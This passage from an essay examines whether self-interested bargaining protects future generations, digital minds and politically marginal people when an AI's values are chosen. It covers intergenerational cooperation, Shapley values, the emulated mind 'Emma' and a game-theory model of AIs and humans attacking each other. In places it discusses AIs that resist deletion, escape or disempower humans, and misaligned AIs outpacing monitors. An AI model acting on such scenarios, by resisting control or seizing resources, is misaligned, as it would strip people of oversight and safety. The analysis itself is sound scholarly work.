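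Arrhenius illustrates the idea with a family. A mother wants her daughter to care for her in old age. The daughter will later depend on a nephew, who will look after her only if he has £10,000 in the bank. Unless the mother sets that money aside for him, the daughter will save for her own old age instead of spending time and money on her mother. If paying for care would cost the mother more than £10,000, she does better to provide for the nephew. He can in a sense punish her for spending the money, even if their lives never overlap.

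The philosopher Joseph Heath turned this idea into a formal model, replying to Kevin Sauvé's objection that if each generation saves for the next only when earlier generations have saved, nobody will ever start. Heath (1997), in *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice*, treats history as an endlessly repeated game between overlapping generations, where a refusal to cooperate can end cooperation. Heath (2025), in *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation*, calls this indirect reciprocity, meaning that the person who benefits you need not be the person you benefit.

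His main example is retirement. Workers in rich countries give up about 20% of their earnings and expect to live in relative comfort for another 18 years without working. But younger people have to produce the goods that retired people consume, and they could back out, for example by letting inflation destroy the value of savings. A note in Heath's 1997 paper describes Canadian baby boomers who wanted to leave the public pension plan. Many expected younger generations to refuse to support it because the boomers had paid in so little, so they wanted to leave first.

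The chain can therefore constrain policy, and Heath argues that it rules out any policy that would permanently destroy the benefits of cooperation. Suppose people know that a policy will make their fields fail permanently in 2080. Just before then, nobody has anything to lose by shirking, because there will be no later cooperation to miss. People a little earlier foresee this, expect no help, and shirk too. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so cooperation breaks down in the present, and the people who adopted the policy suffer for it themselves.

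This reasoning from the end of a game back to its start is called backward induction. Arrhenius is reluctant to base a theory of justice on it because it requires people to be extremely rational. He also notes that it seems to prove that a professor can't give a surprise exam next week, when every student knows that a professor can.

### A harvest that fails in 2080

Even if people do reason this way, Arrhenius shows that the chain permits a great deal. In his model, four people share a cornfield. One person is born every twenty years and everyone lives to eighty. In each twenty-year period, each cooperator gets 2 units for every person cooperating, and anyone who shirks gets 3 more than a cooperator. If nobody cooperates, each gets 3. The oldest person always shirks, since nobody can punish someone who won't be around for the next period. The others cooperate because shirking would end the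 arrangement. So in a normal period the three younger people get 6 units each and the oldest gets 9.

Now suppose the four people alive between 2000 and 2020 can use a fertiliser that raises the return on cooperation from 2 to 3 for that period. Its only drawback is that the field will produce nothing from 2080 to 2100. All four will be dead by 2080. Adding up Arrhenius's payoffs from 2000 onwards gives these totals.

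| Born | Dies | Units without fertiliser | Units with fertiliser | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2020 | 9 | 12 | +3 |
| 1960 | 2040 | 15 | 18 | +3 |
| 1980 | 2060 | 21 | 24 | +3 |
| 2000 | 2080 | 27 | 28 | +1 |
| 2020 | 2100 | 27 | 22 | −5 |
| 2040 | 2120 | 27 | 22 | −5 |
| 2060 | 2140 | 27 | 22 | −5 |
| 2080 | 2160 | 27 | 24 | −3 |

Everyone who takes part in the decision gains. They get 10 extra units between them, and the next four people lose 18.

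The chain does pass a little of the harm back. The person born in 2020 knows there will be nothing to share after 2080 and starts shirking twenty years early, so the person born in 2000 loses two units. But that person has already gained three from the fertiliser. If the field failed from 2100 to 2120 instead, this loss would disappear, and all four would gain three units.

The victims could threaten to stop cooperating, but carrying out the threat would leave them worse off. The person born in 2060 gets 22 units by cooperating before and after the bad years and at most 14 by refusing from the start. Nobody has reason to believe the threat, so it can't deter anyone from using the fertiliser. The people of 2100 can then use the fertiliser again, at the expense of people who come after them.

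The damage can also last longer. The chain fails to prevent damage lasting two generations when four are alive at once, or six generations when eight are alive, as in Heath's model. Arrhenius observes that the answer depends on where we draw the line between generations, which seems arbitrary.

Even permanent damage goes unpunished if people still gain slightly by cooperating. Suppose the fertiliser reduced all harvests after 2080 to slightly more than the 3 units that people could get without cooperating. They would be far poorer than their ancestors but would still do best by cooperating. They would be even worse off if the fertiliser also ruined the rivers and forests they could live on by themselves. If they got 1 unit by cooperating and nothing otherwise, they would have to cooperate to survive and would be even less able to punish anyone.

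Heath accepts that many arrangements are stable among self-interested people, including inefficient ones. He proposes choosing among them by imagining a bargain in which earlier and later generations share the gains roughly equally. According to Arrhenius, Heath writes that the theorist is free at this point "to make something up". Arrhenius replies that the fair result then comes entirely from the imagined bargain, and he seems to be right. Heath's model does show that fair treatment of later generations could last if people already expected it of one another. But it gives the living no selfish reason to choose that arrangement over one that lets them use the fertiliser.

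Climate change has a similar structure. People alive now get most of the benefit of cheap energy, and most of the harm comes later. Gardiner cites an estimate by David Archer that 17–33% of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the air in a thousand years. Gardiner thinks overlap between generations complicates the problem without resolving it. In *A Contract on Future Generations?*, he argues that Gauthier's and Rawls's attempts to connect generations by a chain have so far been inadequate.

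Gardiner also warns against treating climate change as a bargain between countries that represent their citizens "in perpetuity", because this assumes away the intergenerational problem. The same mistake is easy to make with A and B. If A's leaders bargain for everyone who will ever live in A, future people are represented only because the writer assumed they were. If the leaders bargain only for living citizens, they can make a deal that prevents a war over the AI but still uses up what later people will need.

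*Why we need future generations* defends a more direct connection. People invest partly because they expect that later people will exist and be reasonably well off, so the living have an economic interest in those people existing and doing well. This gives the living a reason to avoid some disasters. But the unborn, like the hens A needs, can't hold out for better terms by refusing to exist or prosper.

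A powerful AI could weaken the chain further. Heath's retired workers depend on the young to do the work. If machines grow the food and nurse the old, the young have much less to withhold. And if the builders make the AI's values permanent, later generations won't be able to renegotiate them. Choosing an AI's values may therefore be closer to Gardiner's case of generations that never meet than to Heath's pensions.

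### Groups that could exhaust a shared resource

People don't always take advantage of those who come later. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested this with a game for groups of five. Each group received a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 units or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. Each group had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Later groups had no way to reward or punish earlier ones, so a purely selfish player would take all 20 units.

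When members decided individually, 68% took 10 units or fewer, a fair share of what the pool could bear. But if four members took 10 and the fifth took 20, the pool was destroyed. The researchers started 20 pools, and 18 of the games continued to a second group. Only 4 of those 18 groups found a full pool. Two pools survived to the third group, and none to the fourth.

The researchers then started another 20 pools with a different rule. Each member proposed an amount, and everyone received the median, the middle of the five proposals when put in order. If three people propose 10 and two propose 20, everyone gets 10 and the pool survives. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended. Voting also raised the share of players choosing 10 or less to 88%. Hauser and colleagues attribute this partly to people who are willing to hold back as long as others do too.

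Voting remained fairly effective when another group was less likely to follow, or when the pool could withstand less extraction. It was much less effective when it bound only three of the five members. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations under full voting, compared with 1.5% under partial voting.

Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, found a similar pattern with a limit of 40 units. When groups knew the limit, they refilled the pool 16.7% of the time without voting and 87.5% of the time with it. When they knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50, the rates were 23.1% and 84.6%. The researchers also applied the median rule to choices that people had made without voting. In simulations with a known limit, this raised the refill rate from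 19.1% to 32.8%, compared with 90.3% for people who knew they were voting, so most of the improvement came from people choosing smaller amounts. When the limit was uncertain, most of the improvement came from the median rule itself.

These results are encouraging for future people, but they don't support the coalition argument. Median voting gives later groups no power, and as Hauser and colleagues point out, selfish players would use their votes to empty the pool. The pools survived because most players were willing to give something up for strangers who could never repay them, and the voting rule stopped a minority from depleting the pools.

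It's uncertain how far such goodwill would extend to an AI project. In the 2023 experiment each unit was worth 5 cents, so taking 8 units instead of 20 cost a player 60 cents. An investor or a government might have to give up far more. The failure of partial voting is also discouraging, because rival governments can stay outside an agreement as easily as the two players who weren't bound by the vote.

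How well the coalition argument protects future people depends on when they will live and what kind of harm they face. People who will be working when today's children are old have some bargaining power if the old still need their work. This chain of dependence between generations may also discourage policies that would end cooperation forever. But the coalition argument gives the living no reason to avoid a harm that begins after they die and still leaves later people something to cooperate for.

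The test's result for future generations is less certain than its result for animals. In *Justice Across Generations*, Gentile (2026) describes the relationship between reciprocity and justice across generations as more contested than people commonly assume. Heath may also be right that an expectation of fair treatment could sustain itself once it existed. But a defender of the coalition argument would still have to explain why self-interested people would create that expectation when they could use the fertiliser instead.

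## Applying the test to digital minds and politically marginal people

Digital minds and politically marginal people can gain and lose bargaining power. Workers can form a union, a group without the vote can win it, and the owner of a digital mind can put it in charge of a factory or switch it off. So the strength of the coalition argument for treating these groups fairly can change from one year to the next.

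In the example with two blocs, C got nothing because it had nothing to withhold. Suppose C now runs machinery that produces 30 of the 120 units. If C stops work, A and B can secure only 90. C still secures nothing on its own, and it adds nothing to what either bloc can secure without the other. C therefore adds 30 units only when it joins last, which happens in two of the six orders. Its Shapley value is 10, and A and B get 55 each.

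Nash's method gives the same answer if the fallback is the deal that A and B would make without C. In that deal, A and B would take 45 units each. Including C adds 30 units, which the three parties split equally, gaining 10 each. This time the blocs have no reason to exclude C, since they would then have 90 units between them instead of 110.

C's Shapley value here is always a third of what it can withhold, so it can change while C's moral status stays the same. If C could withhold only 3 units, it would get 1. If it could block all 80 units that an agreement saves, it would get 26.67, as it did when it had a veto.

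In this calculation, blocs A and B would each gain 5 units if C lost the ability to stop work, so they have a selfish reason to take that ability away whenever doing so would use up less than 10 of their units in total.

C does worse if it has a rival. Suppose D could run the same machinery and the blocs need only one operator. The Shapley value gives C and D 2.5 units each, and open bidding between them could drive the operator's share to zero. If they agree to stop work at the same time, they count as one party again and have 10 units to share.

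### Minds that matter but can't refuse

A digital mind can matter morally yet have no leverage. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company, OpenMind, that builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, from scans of thousands of volunteers. By the time OpenMind releases her, there is good scientific evidence that she is conscious, and her mental abilities match or exceed a normal adult's.

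OpenMind wants Emma to be safe as well as useful. It tricks her into believing she has escaped, watches what she does, and erases her memory and adjusts her mind if it dislikes the result. It deletes many versions of her. It also trains her to avoid reflecting on her own values or trying to copy herself. Bradley and Saad list ten ways this treatment plausibly wrongs her. One is exploitation, because she works without pay or free consent. Another is disenfranchisement, because she can't vote, own property or make contracts of her own accord.

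Emma's labour is valuable and in huge demand, but she has no bargaining power. If she refused a task, OpenMind could return her to a state in which she believes she has just come back from a pleasant holiday, and then ask again. The formulas credit what she produces to her owner, as they do with the hens. But she could understand an offer about an AI's values and turn it down, which the hens can't do, so she is powerless only because OpenMind has made sure that her refusals don't matter.

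OpenMind might try to make Emma glad to serve, but Bradley and Saad doubt that this would excuse it, because the process that produces her consent begins before she can consent to it and relies on deceiving her. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that an AI capable of informed consent shouldn't work without it, but that consent isn't always enough to protect an AI, even one as clever as a human adult. They worry especially about an unusually compliant mind that copies itself to meet demand and becomes "an enormous exploited underclass". Copying also takes away bargaining power, because one willing copy can replace all the copies that refuse, just as D can replace C.

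Strategic reasoning can even count against Emma. OpenMind might say that if it slowed down to treat her well, a less scrupulous rival would capture the market and treat its emulations worse. Bradley and Saad reply that companies that act on this excuse tend to create the race they fear, though they admit that this may not fully answer the excuse. The companies could agree to slow down together, but the coalition argument would give them no reason to include Emma's welfare in the agreement.

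### AI rights as a bargain

More powerful AIs could expect better terms. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) considers AIs that have goals humans don't share, can plan strategically, and are moderately powerful. Such AIs are hard for humans to control but can't easily defeat humans. Under current law they would be property, and their owners could switch them off or reprogram them.

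Salib and Goldstein model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack.

Whether a legal right not to be deleted would help depends heavily on the numbers in the model. In one version, humans exploit the AIs within legal limits and get 3,500, while the AIs obey and get 1,500, which is better for them than fighting. But if a lone attacker would get 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement can work. The AIs would need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AIs to leaving them alone, which adds up to more than 3,999. A promise of this right is also hard to believe, because everything it gives to AIs comes at humans' expense, and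 humans could later withdraw it.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Courts can enforce ordinary sales like this, though they couldn't enforce a promise not to start a war, since the winner could destroy the court. A long series of profitable sales could be worth more to each side than anything it could seize. Each side would still do best to attack if it expected the other to attack, but granting the rights could help here too, by showing that humans intend to cooperate.

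This coalition argument is unusually candid. They write that under their approach "it does not matter at all whether AIs are moral patients". They count this as an advantage because the approach could be adopted before the science of consciousness is settled. It also doesn't rely on human generosity, which they think has a poor record, citing factory farming. They add that the same rights would improve AIs' lives if AIs turned out to have welfare.

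That is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a selfish reason for AI rights must be bad for AIs. But the argument helps only moderately powerful AIs. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that rights for a weak AI that humans can easily control would do little to reduce the risk of conflict, and that an AI that could win with trivial losses would have no reason to keep a bargain. Emma is at the weak end because OpenMind has deliberately kept her there.

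A weak party may also suffer because others expect it to become strong. Salib and Goldstein discuss the "Thucydides Trap", in which the stronger side attacks now because it expects to be the weaker side later. If A and B expect C to take over the machinery next year, they may try to prevent that this year instead of just ignoring C.

### Leverage without welfare

A system can also have leverage without being a moral patient. A program that runs an electricity grid might pursue a target its designers set badly. It has no experiences and nothing can go well or badly for it, but it will cut the supply unless people give it more computing power. A and B have as much selfish reason to bargain with this program as with a conscious being that could do the same damage.

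| Digital mind | Does it matter morally? | Units it can withhold | Its Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| A conscious AI that runs C's machinery | Yes | 30 | 10 |
| An unconscious program that runs the grid | No | 60 | 20 |

The coalition argument ranks the three parties by leverage. With these invented numbers, the only party that can't suffer gets the most. Facts about suffering could change the ranking only if they changed what somebody could withhold.

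*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that powerful agents with good alternatives may not accept a method that gives every agent's preferences equal weight as a basis for cooperation. Setting the weights by bargaining avoids that problem, but the paper says it comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'". It also gives no guidance to parties who want to help the vulnerable regardless of their power.

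Shulman and Bostrom also point out that power could shift quickly. People could copy digital minds as fast as they could build or buy hardware, so these minds might vastly outnumber humans within a fraction of a lifetime. If each had a vote, they would control taxes and property law. If each had an equal claim to a basic income, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. They note that some contractarian theories might entitle humans to a large share while humans are much more powerful than digital minds. That defence of human privilege would fail once digital minds became more powerful than humans.

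### When humans are the weak party

Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners a mutualism. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, November 2026) uses a bargaining model to argue that we can't count on the relationship between humans and AI staying good for both as AI becomes more capable, unless the AI cares about humans. Some people hope it will stay good because humans and AI will always need each other.

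In the model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. A share *x* is worth 1 − e^(−*sx*) to humans, where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans have everything and *s* is 1, which gives them a payoff of about 0.63. If AI raises *s* to 5, a fifth of the resources gives them the same payoff.

The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity it would keep without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. Its alignment, α, is the weight it puts on the human payoff compared with its own goal. When α is 0, it gives humans resources only in return for something.

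Such an AI gains at most 1 − θ of its full output from human cooperation, so it won't give up more than that share of the resources. If humans need a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before, and a fifth is also enough to keep their work going, then both sides can benefit only if θ is below 0.8. Greater AI capability doesn't change this condition, because it raises the AI's output with and without humans in the same proportion. But if θ reaches 1, no bargain can benefit both sides.

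Humans might still get a tolerable deal by threatening to damage the AI. Mohseni doesn't count this as mutualism, because the AI would be better off without humans. The threat would also weaken over time if the AI's output grew faster than the damage they could do.

Being needed doesn't guarantee good terms either. Suppose the AI depends on humans completely, but a tenth of the resources is enough to keep them working, and humans would lose half of what they had before AI if talks broke down. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it will offer about a tenth. Humans will accept, because that is worth 0.39 to them and a breakdown would leave them with 0.32. They will still be much worse off than before AI, when they had 0.63, because bargaining protects a party only against doing worse than its disagreement point.

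Once the AI is fully independent, only its concern for humans can keep them as well off as before. Mohseni proves that α must then be at least κ*x*/(κ*x* + 0.63), where κ is the AI's output per unit of resources and *x* is the share humans need. If *x* is a fifth, the minimum is about 0.76 when κ is 10 and 0.97 when κ is 100. These figures depend on the units used to compare the two payoffs. The claim that the minimum approaches 1 also assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that the value it gets from extra resources grows without limit relative to the value humans get from them.

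Competition among AIs could make this concern hard to preserve. Suppose AIs that keep more resources spread faster, and aligned AIs leave 20% of theirs to humans. Misaligned AIs leave nothing, so they will spread faster unless penalties take at least 20% of their resources on average. If monitors catch half of them and take 30% of the resources of those they catch, the average loss is only 15%, which is too small to remove their advantage.

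The main weakness of the argument is that Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that more capable AI will need humans less and have less to fear from them. Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful, arguing that even an AI that is better than humans at everything could gain by leaving some jobs to them and using its own time for more valuable work. Mohseni replies that this isn't enough, because human help must be worth more to the AI than the resources humans need to live as well as before. The reply is correct within the model, so the disagreement is mostly about how much human work will be worth, which nobody knows yet.

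If the assumptions are right, humans could end up in C's original position, so they have a personal stake in whether a weak party can rely on anything besides the coalition argument.

### Anthropic's rule against cruelty

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already has a policy that protects an AI with hardly any leverage. In October 2026 it announced that from 12 November it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. According to *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026), the rule is for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no apparent purpose, and it exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction, and testing and research. Claude enforces the rule by ending the conversation, an ability Anthropic first gave two models in August 2025 as part of its work on possible model welfare.

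Anthropic gives its reason for caution in Claude's constitution, a document that describes the values it wants Claude to have and that it uses in training. The company isn't sure whether Claude is a moral patient, but it considers the issue "live enough to warrant caution". This is a moral reason by the harmless-and-useless test, because it would be just as strong if Claude could neither help nor harm anyone. Claude's ability to leave a conversation gives it a little leverage over an abusive user but none over Anthropic, which can take the ability away.

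Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had already attacked the constitution in September. *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) argues that AIs aren't conscious and don't suffer. It also says that an AI more capable than all of humanity would be immensely hard to control regardless, and perhaps impossible if its training has taught it that it may be conscious and have rights. *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he has since ruled out comparable measures at Microsoft.

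If he is right about consciousness, Claude has no welfare for the rule to protect. His argument about control doesn't depend on that, since an AI that believed it had rights could be hard to control whether or not it was conscious. The argument gives a reason to keep a possible party from gaining leverage, much as A and B have a reason to prevent C from withholding its 30 units. But it applies more clearly to the constitution than to the cruelty rule, because a company could stop users from tormenting a model without teaching the model that it has rights.

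Salib and Goldstein conclude almost the opposite, that an AI with property and contracts is easier to deter because it has something to lose. The two positions may be compatible, since Suleyman wants to prevent AIs from escaping human control, while Salib and Goldstein ask what to do about AIs that humans can no longer easily control. Neither argument gives anyone a strategic reason to be kind to Emma.

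### Votes, labour and unrest

Nobody needs a theory of consciousness to know that a stateless refugee matters. Politically marginal people differ in their leverage, which comes mainly from votes, labour and the capacity for unrest.

The power of a vote depends on how other people vote. Suppose three parties hold 45, 45 and 10 of the 100 seats in a parliament. Any two make a majority, so by Shapley's method the small party has as much power as either large one. If one large party takes six seats from the other, it has 51 seats, a majority, and the small party has no power, although its supporters are as numerous as before and need the same things. The refugee, who has no vote, can't be part of any majority.

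Labour gives people power if they can withhold it and employers can't easily replace them. C has this power when it runs the machinery, though D shows how easily a replacement can take it away. The need to be hard to replace is also why a union can win something for workers who would get almost nothing by bargaining separately.

The best-known account of how unrest produces lasting power is *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people, who could then tax them, because the elites feared revolution and couldn't prevent it with promises of payment. Suppose the poor can organise a revolt only one year in ten. In that year the elite will promise them a payment every year, but the poor know that the elite will have no reason to pay in the other nine. The vote is worth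 more to the poor because they keep it after the threat of revolt has passed.

The model also implies that if the poor can threaten revolt nearly all the time, the elite's promises become believable and it doesn't have to share the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may help explain why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, built a welfare state without the kind of democratic reform that Britain had. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico doubt that fear of revolt was the main cause of Britain's reform. They argue that much of the British elite wanted a wider electorate because it would push politicians to spend on public goods instead of favours.

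If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, a group with temporary leverage should use it to get permanent terms. Mohseni similarly advises that, while humans can still halt AI development, they should build devices that commit AI to future terms. But this advice is useless to an isolated tribe that has never had any leverage.

### Customs that settle against small groups

Even people with some leverage may get less than the formulas give them. In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor uses models in which groups learn by trial and error how much to demand from each other. Suppose members of a large group and a small group meet in pairs to divide 10 units. Each person demands 4, 5 or 6. If the demands total 10 or less, both people get what they asked for. Otherwise, they get nothing.

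At first, all three demands are equally common. Demanding 4 always succeeds, demanding 5 succeeds two times in three, for an average of 3.33, and demanding 6 succeeds one time in three, for an average of 2. So 4 is the best demand. Members of the small group meet the large group constantly and learn this fast. Members of the large group rarely meet the small group, so they learn more slowly. By the time they adjust, most of the small group members they meet are demanding 4, and they discover that they can demand 6.

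From then on, neither side can gain by changing its demand. For example, someone from the small group who asks for 5 gets nothing. O'Connor calls this the cultural Red King effect. It can arise even when nobody makes a threat and both groups have the same fallback. With other starting habits, faster learning can help the small group instead. In related models, a group with a better fallback is more likely to end up with the larger share.

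This is a problem for the coalition argument's premise that fair terms are the easiest to settle on. If everyone has grown up with a 6–4 split, each person can expect the others to find it obvious. Two groups bargaining over an AI's values might then settle on it without noticing that they had a choice.

Unequal influence can also become part of the AI itself. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) gives the example of predictive policing systems that learn from biased arrest records. The communities these systems affect most have the least access to ways of correcting them.

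### Machines in place of workers

AI could weaken all three sources of marginal people's power, beginning with labour. Mohseni cites Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) for the claim that once machines can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human work. In the example, if a program could do most of C's job, so that C could withhold only 6 units instead of 30, C's Shapley value would fall from 10 to 2.

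Labour also affects politics. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states and economies have served people's interests partly because they relied on people's work and thought. A government that could raise revenue from machines and use them to put down a revolt would have less to fear from a strike or a riot. People might keep their votes, but the government would lose less by ignoring election results. Mohseni compares this with states that depend little on their citizens' taxes, which tend to be less accountable to the public.

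The loss of power would be uneven. Mohseni proves that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have if talks failed. In a computed example, a small elite controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as computing hardware. Even if the AI cares nothing for this elite, its members stay better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent of humans. Everyone else starts to depend on the AI caring about them much earlier, so most people could have very little bargaining power even while humanity as a whole had plenty.

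New kinds of work might keep appearing, which would preserve some of the value of human labour. But politically marginal people are often easy to replace already, so they would probably lose their leverage before most other workers. Giving every living human equal weight would protect them however weak they became, provided people with power had a reason to accept it.

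## Testing whether self-interest can bring the powerless back in

The calculations so far assume that blocs A and B can refuse a deal today and expect to be able to refuse one tomorrow. Most members of a real coalition are less secure. A small country, or a worker whose skill is going out of date, has a little bargaining power now and can easily imagine having none.

Selfish people might have a reason to protect the powerless if they worry about being excluded or becoming dependent themselves. Weak members of a coalition may want a boundary so simple that nobody can move it to leave them out. People who might one day depend on others may want a rule that supports everyone who is dependent. Defenders of the coalition argument can use both replies to its critics, because neither adds a moral premise.

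### The fear that the line will move

Yudkowsky's CEV would count young children, tribes that have never heard of AI, and any cryonics patients (people frozen after death in the hope of revival) who turn out to be retrievable. None of them can currently support or oppose anything. Yudkowsky gives moral reasons for including them, and also two strategic ones. The first is that their relatives might take offence if they were left out. This protects most children, because their parents have power, but it does little for an isolated tribe, whose relatives have never heard of AI either. The second is that including them keeps the boundary of who counts simple, and only this strategic reason covers the tribe.

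Some defenders of CEV illustrate the value of a simple boundary with the Sentinelese, an island people in the Indian Ocean who reject contact with outsiders. Nobody expects them to demand a share. But if the negotiators leave them out, it becomes less clear where the boundary should go, and a member with little influence may wonder whether they will be excluded next.

The same defenders imagine a mob that is about to build an AI to serve only its own members. Once the mob has this AI, outsiders can't stop it, so their best chance is to band together earlier and press the likely members to promise not to exclude anyone. They have a selfish reason to ask for this on behalf of all humans, not just their current allies, because the alliance may change and leave some of them out.

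The earlier example can show how strong this fear has to be. Suppose the 120 units are divided among 120 people, with 30 in A, 70 in B and 20 in C. Equal weight for everyone gives each person one unit, so A gets 30, B gets 70 and C gets 20. A and B both do better than the 20 each would get from a fight. If they drop C, their 100 members get 1.2 units each.

When the blocs drop C, a person with a weak position in B goes from 1 unit to 1.2, but might then be dropped too and get nothing. A five-in-six chance of 1.2 units has an expected value of 1 unit, so this person should defend C if dropping C would raise their own risk of exclusion by more than one in six.

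With equal weights, the risk of being excluded next that is needed to justify including a group always equals the share of the total that the group would have received. For a thousand islanders in a world of eight billion people, that is about one in eight million. Even a faint worry about being next would justify including them, so the argument works well for small human groups.

This argument depends on somebody needing the weak members of B. If the strong members can manage without them, they can ignore the weak members' fears and drop them along with C.

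The fear also lasts only while the line can move. If the blocs draw the line and permanently fix the AI's values at the same time, anyone inside it is safe and no longer has a self-interested reason to include C. The argument is therefore strongest during long negotiations in which nobody is sure of their place.

Another difficulty is that governments might prefer a different simple rule to "all living humans", such as counting every citizen of every country that signs the agreement. They already keep lists of their citizens, and most citizens wouldn't worry about being excluded. But a stateless refugee would get nothing. The best reply is that a citizenship rule is easier to manipulate, since a government can revoke someone's citizenship more easily than it can persuade everyone else that the person isn't human. People who distrust their own governments might find that convincing, but they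 would need enough influence to insist on the rule that covers all living humans.

### Why the line would stop at humans

If a wide boundary makes weak members safer, an even wider one might seem safer still. Defenders of the human boundary object to widening it on grounds of vagueness, unknown values and burden.

They point out that nobody can define "sentient being" nearly as clearly as "human". The human boundary is clear partly by luck, because the intermediate forms between humans and other animals are extinct. It may not stay clear, since Emma, the emulated human brain in Bradley and Saad's example, would be a hard case, and so is a cryonics patient. But "all mammals" is about as clear as "all humans", so the vagueness of "sentient being" can't explain why the line leaves out cows.

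The answer about values is Yudkowsky's worry about strange wishes, which applies much less to another human than to a spider or an alien. One could ask whether an AI guided equally by humans and spiders would be better than one guided by humans alone, given what spiders do to their prey. But as with hens, a reason not to consult an animal's preferences doesn't justify leaving its welfare unprotected.

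The most serious obstacle for a purely selfish argument is how much people would have to give up to include animals. Suppose an agreement gave equal weight to three animals for every human. Each person's share would fall to a quarter, so a weak member would accept this only if leaving the animals out raised their own risk of exclusion by more than 75 percentage points. Hardly anyone has reason to be that afraid. Excluding hens doesn't suggest that any particular group of humans will be next, because humans and hens are so obviously different.

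An advocate for animals could answer that people who want to exclude a human group often begin by comparing it to animals, and that the comparison would do less damage if animals' interests also counted. This argument has some merit, but it might justify a small weight for animals at most. The weak could probably get more safety for the same sacrifice by strengthening the rule that every human counts.

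A coalition also has to stop adding parties somewhere. If vegans refuse to join without animals, others refuse without their ancestors, and others want weight for forests or for God, they may never reach an agreement. "All living humans" gives them a place to stop, which helps the isolated tribe but not the hens.

### Whether the powerful would accept equal weight

A boundary settles who counts, but not how much. A comment under Yudkowsky's article imagines five people with five different rules:

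- Alice wants equal weight for each living person.
- Bob wants equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate.
- Carol, who is rich, wants weight in proportion to current influence.
- Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants equal weight for all humans who have ever lived.
- Evelyn, who has many children, wants weight for the people who would have existed in future generations.

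The commenter doubts that any of these is a strong coordination point. The natural way to prevent a conflict is to give each party enough influence that it has no reason to start one, and equal weight may not give enough to people who are powerful now. The commenter also asks how someone who became dictator of the world tomorrow should avoid being a jerk. People would justifiably object to dividing all resources equally, and also to leaving everything as it is.

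The commenter's worry is decisive when a party expects more from fighting than equal weight would give it, because equal weight then can't prevent a war. In the example with 120 people, equal weight gives A 30 units because A has 30 people. If A expects only 20 from a fight, it can accept this, although it would like more. But if A is strong enough to expect 50, it will reject equal weight and fight unless B offers it a better deal.

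Sceptics add that they know of no bargain settled by weighing everyone in the world equally. They expect a few leaders to negotiate an improvised division, as leaders usually do. Even in democracies, voters mostly just choose who will make the decisions.

Defenders reply that many countries already choose their governments by something close to one person, one vote, and that extending it would be a fairly small step. They also argue that people who expect to lose a competition for influence can unite around an equal division more easily than around any unequal one.

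This argument is better than the claim that equal weight is easy to check, since "half for A and half for B" is just as easy to check. But it works only if the likely losers together have enough power to obstruct the project. If the last few investors and heads of state can finish it without them, an agreement among the losers won't help much.

The argument could still support the human boundary even if it doesn't support equal weight. A and B might give every living person a little weight and keep most of it for themselves. A weak member's fear of being left out is a reason to want everybody included, but not to want everybody weighted equally. This unequal split seems a more likely result of the argument than CEV's equal weights, and it could leave C's 20 people with very little.

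### Vanderschraaf's provider-recipient game

According to the insurance reply, selfish people may want those who can work to support those who can't, because anybody can fall ill and need support at any time. This easily explains why people keep their claims while they are temporarily helpless. Van Schoelandt observes in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* that hardly any society holds that people lose their claims to justice when they sleep at night.

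It is harder to explain why selfish people would support someone who can never contribute. Critics of justice as mutual advantage think the theory can't explain this, a criticism known as the Vulnerability Objection. Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, replies that the critics assume a "Contribution Requirement", under which only people who can and do contribute are owed a share. He uses a game to argue that the theory can do without this requirement.

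Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, examines the version of the game in Vanderschraaf's later book, *Strategic Justice*. The players meet over many periods and never know which will be the last.

1. In each period, some people are active and others inactive. An active person is either a provider or an active recipient, and chance assigns the roles.
2. Each provider makes a good and meets one recipient. The pairs change every period.
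3. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so the provider decides how much to give. An active recipient can reject the provider's offer, which destroys the good for both of them.
4. A person is innocent until they offer less than half to someone innocent. That makes them guilty.
5. Providers offer half to innocent people and nothing to guilty people. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject any offer from a guilty one, however generous it is.

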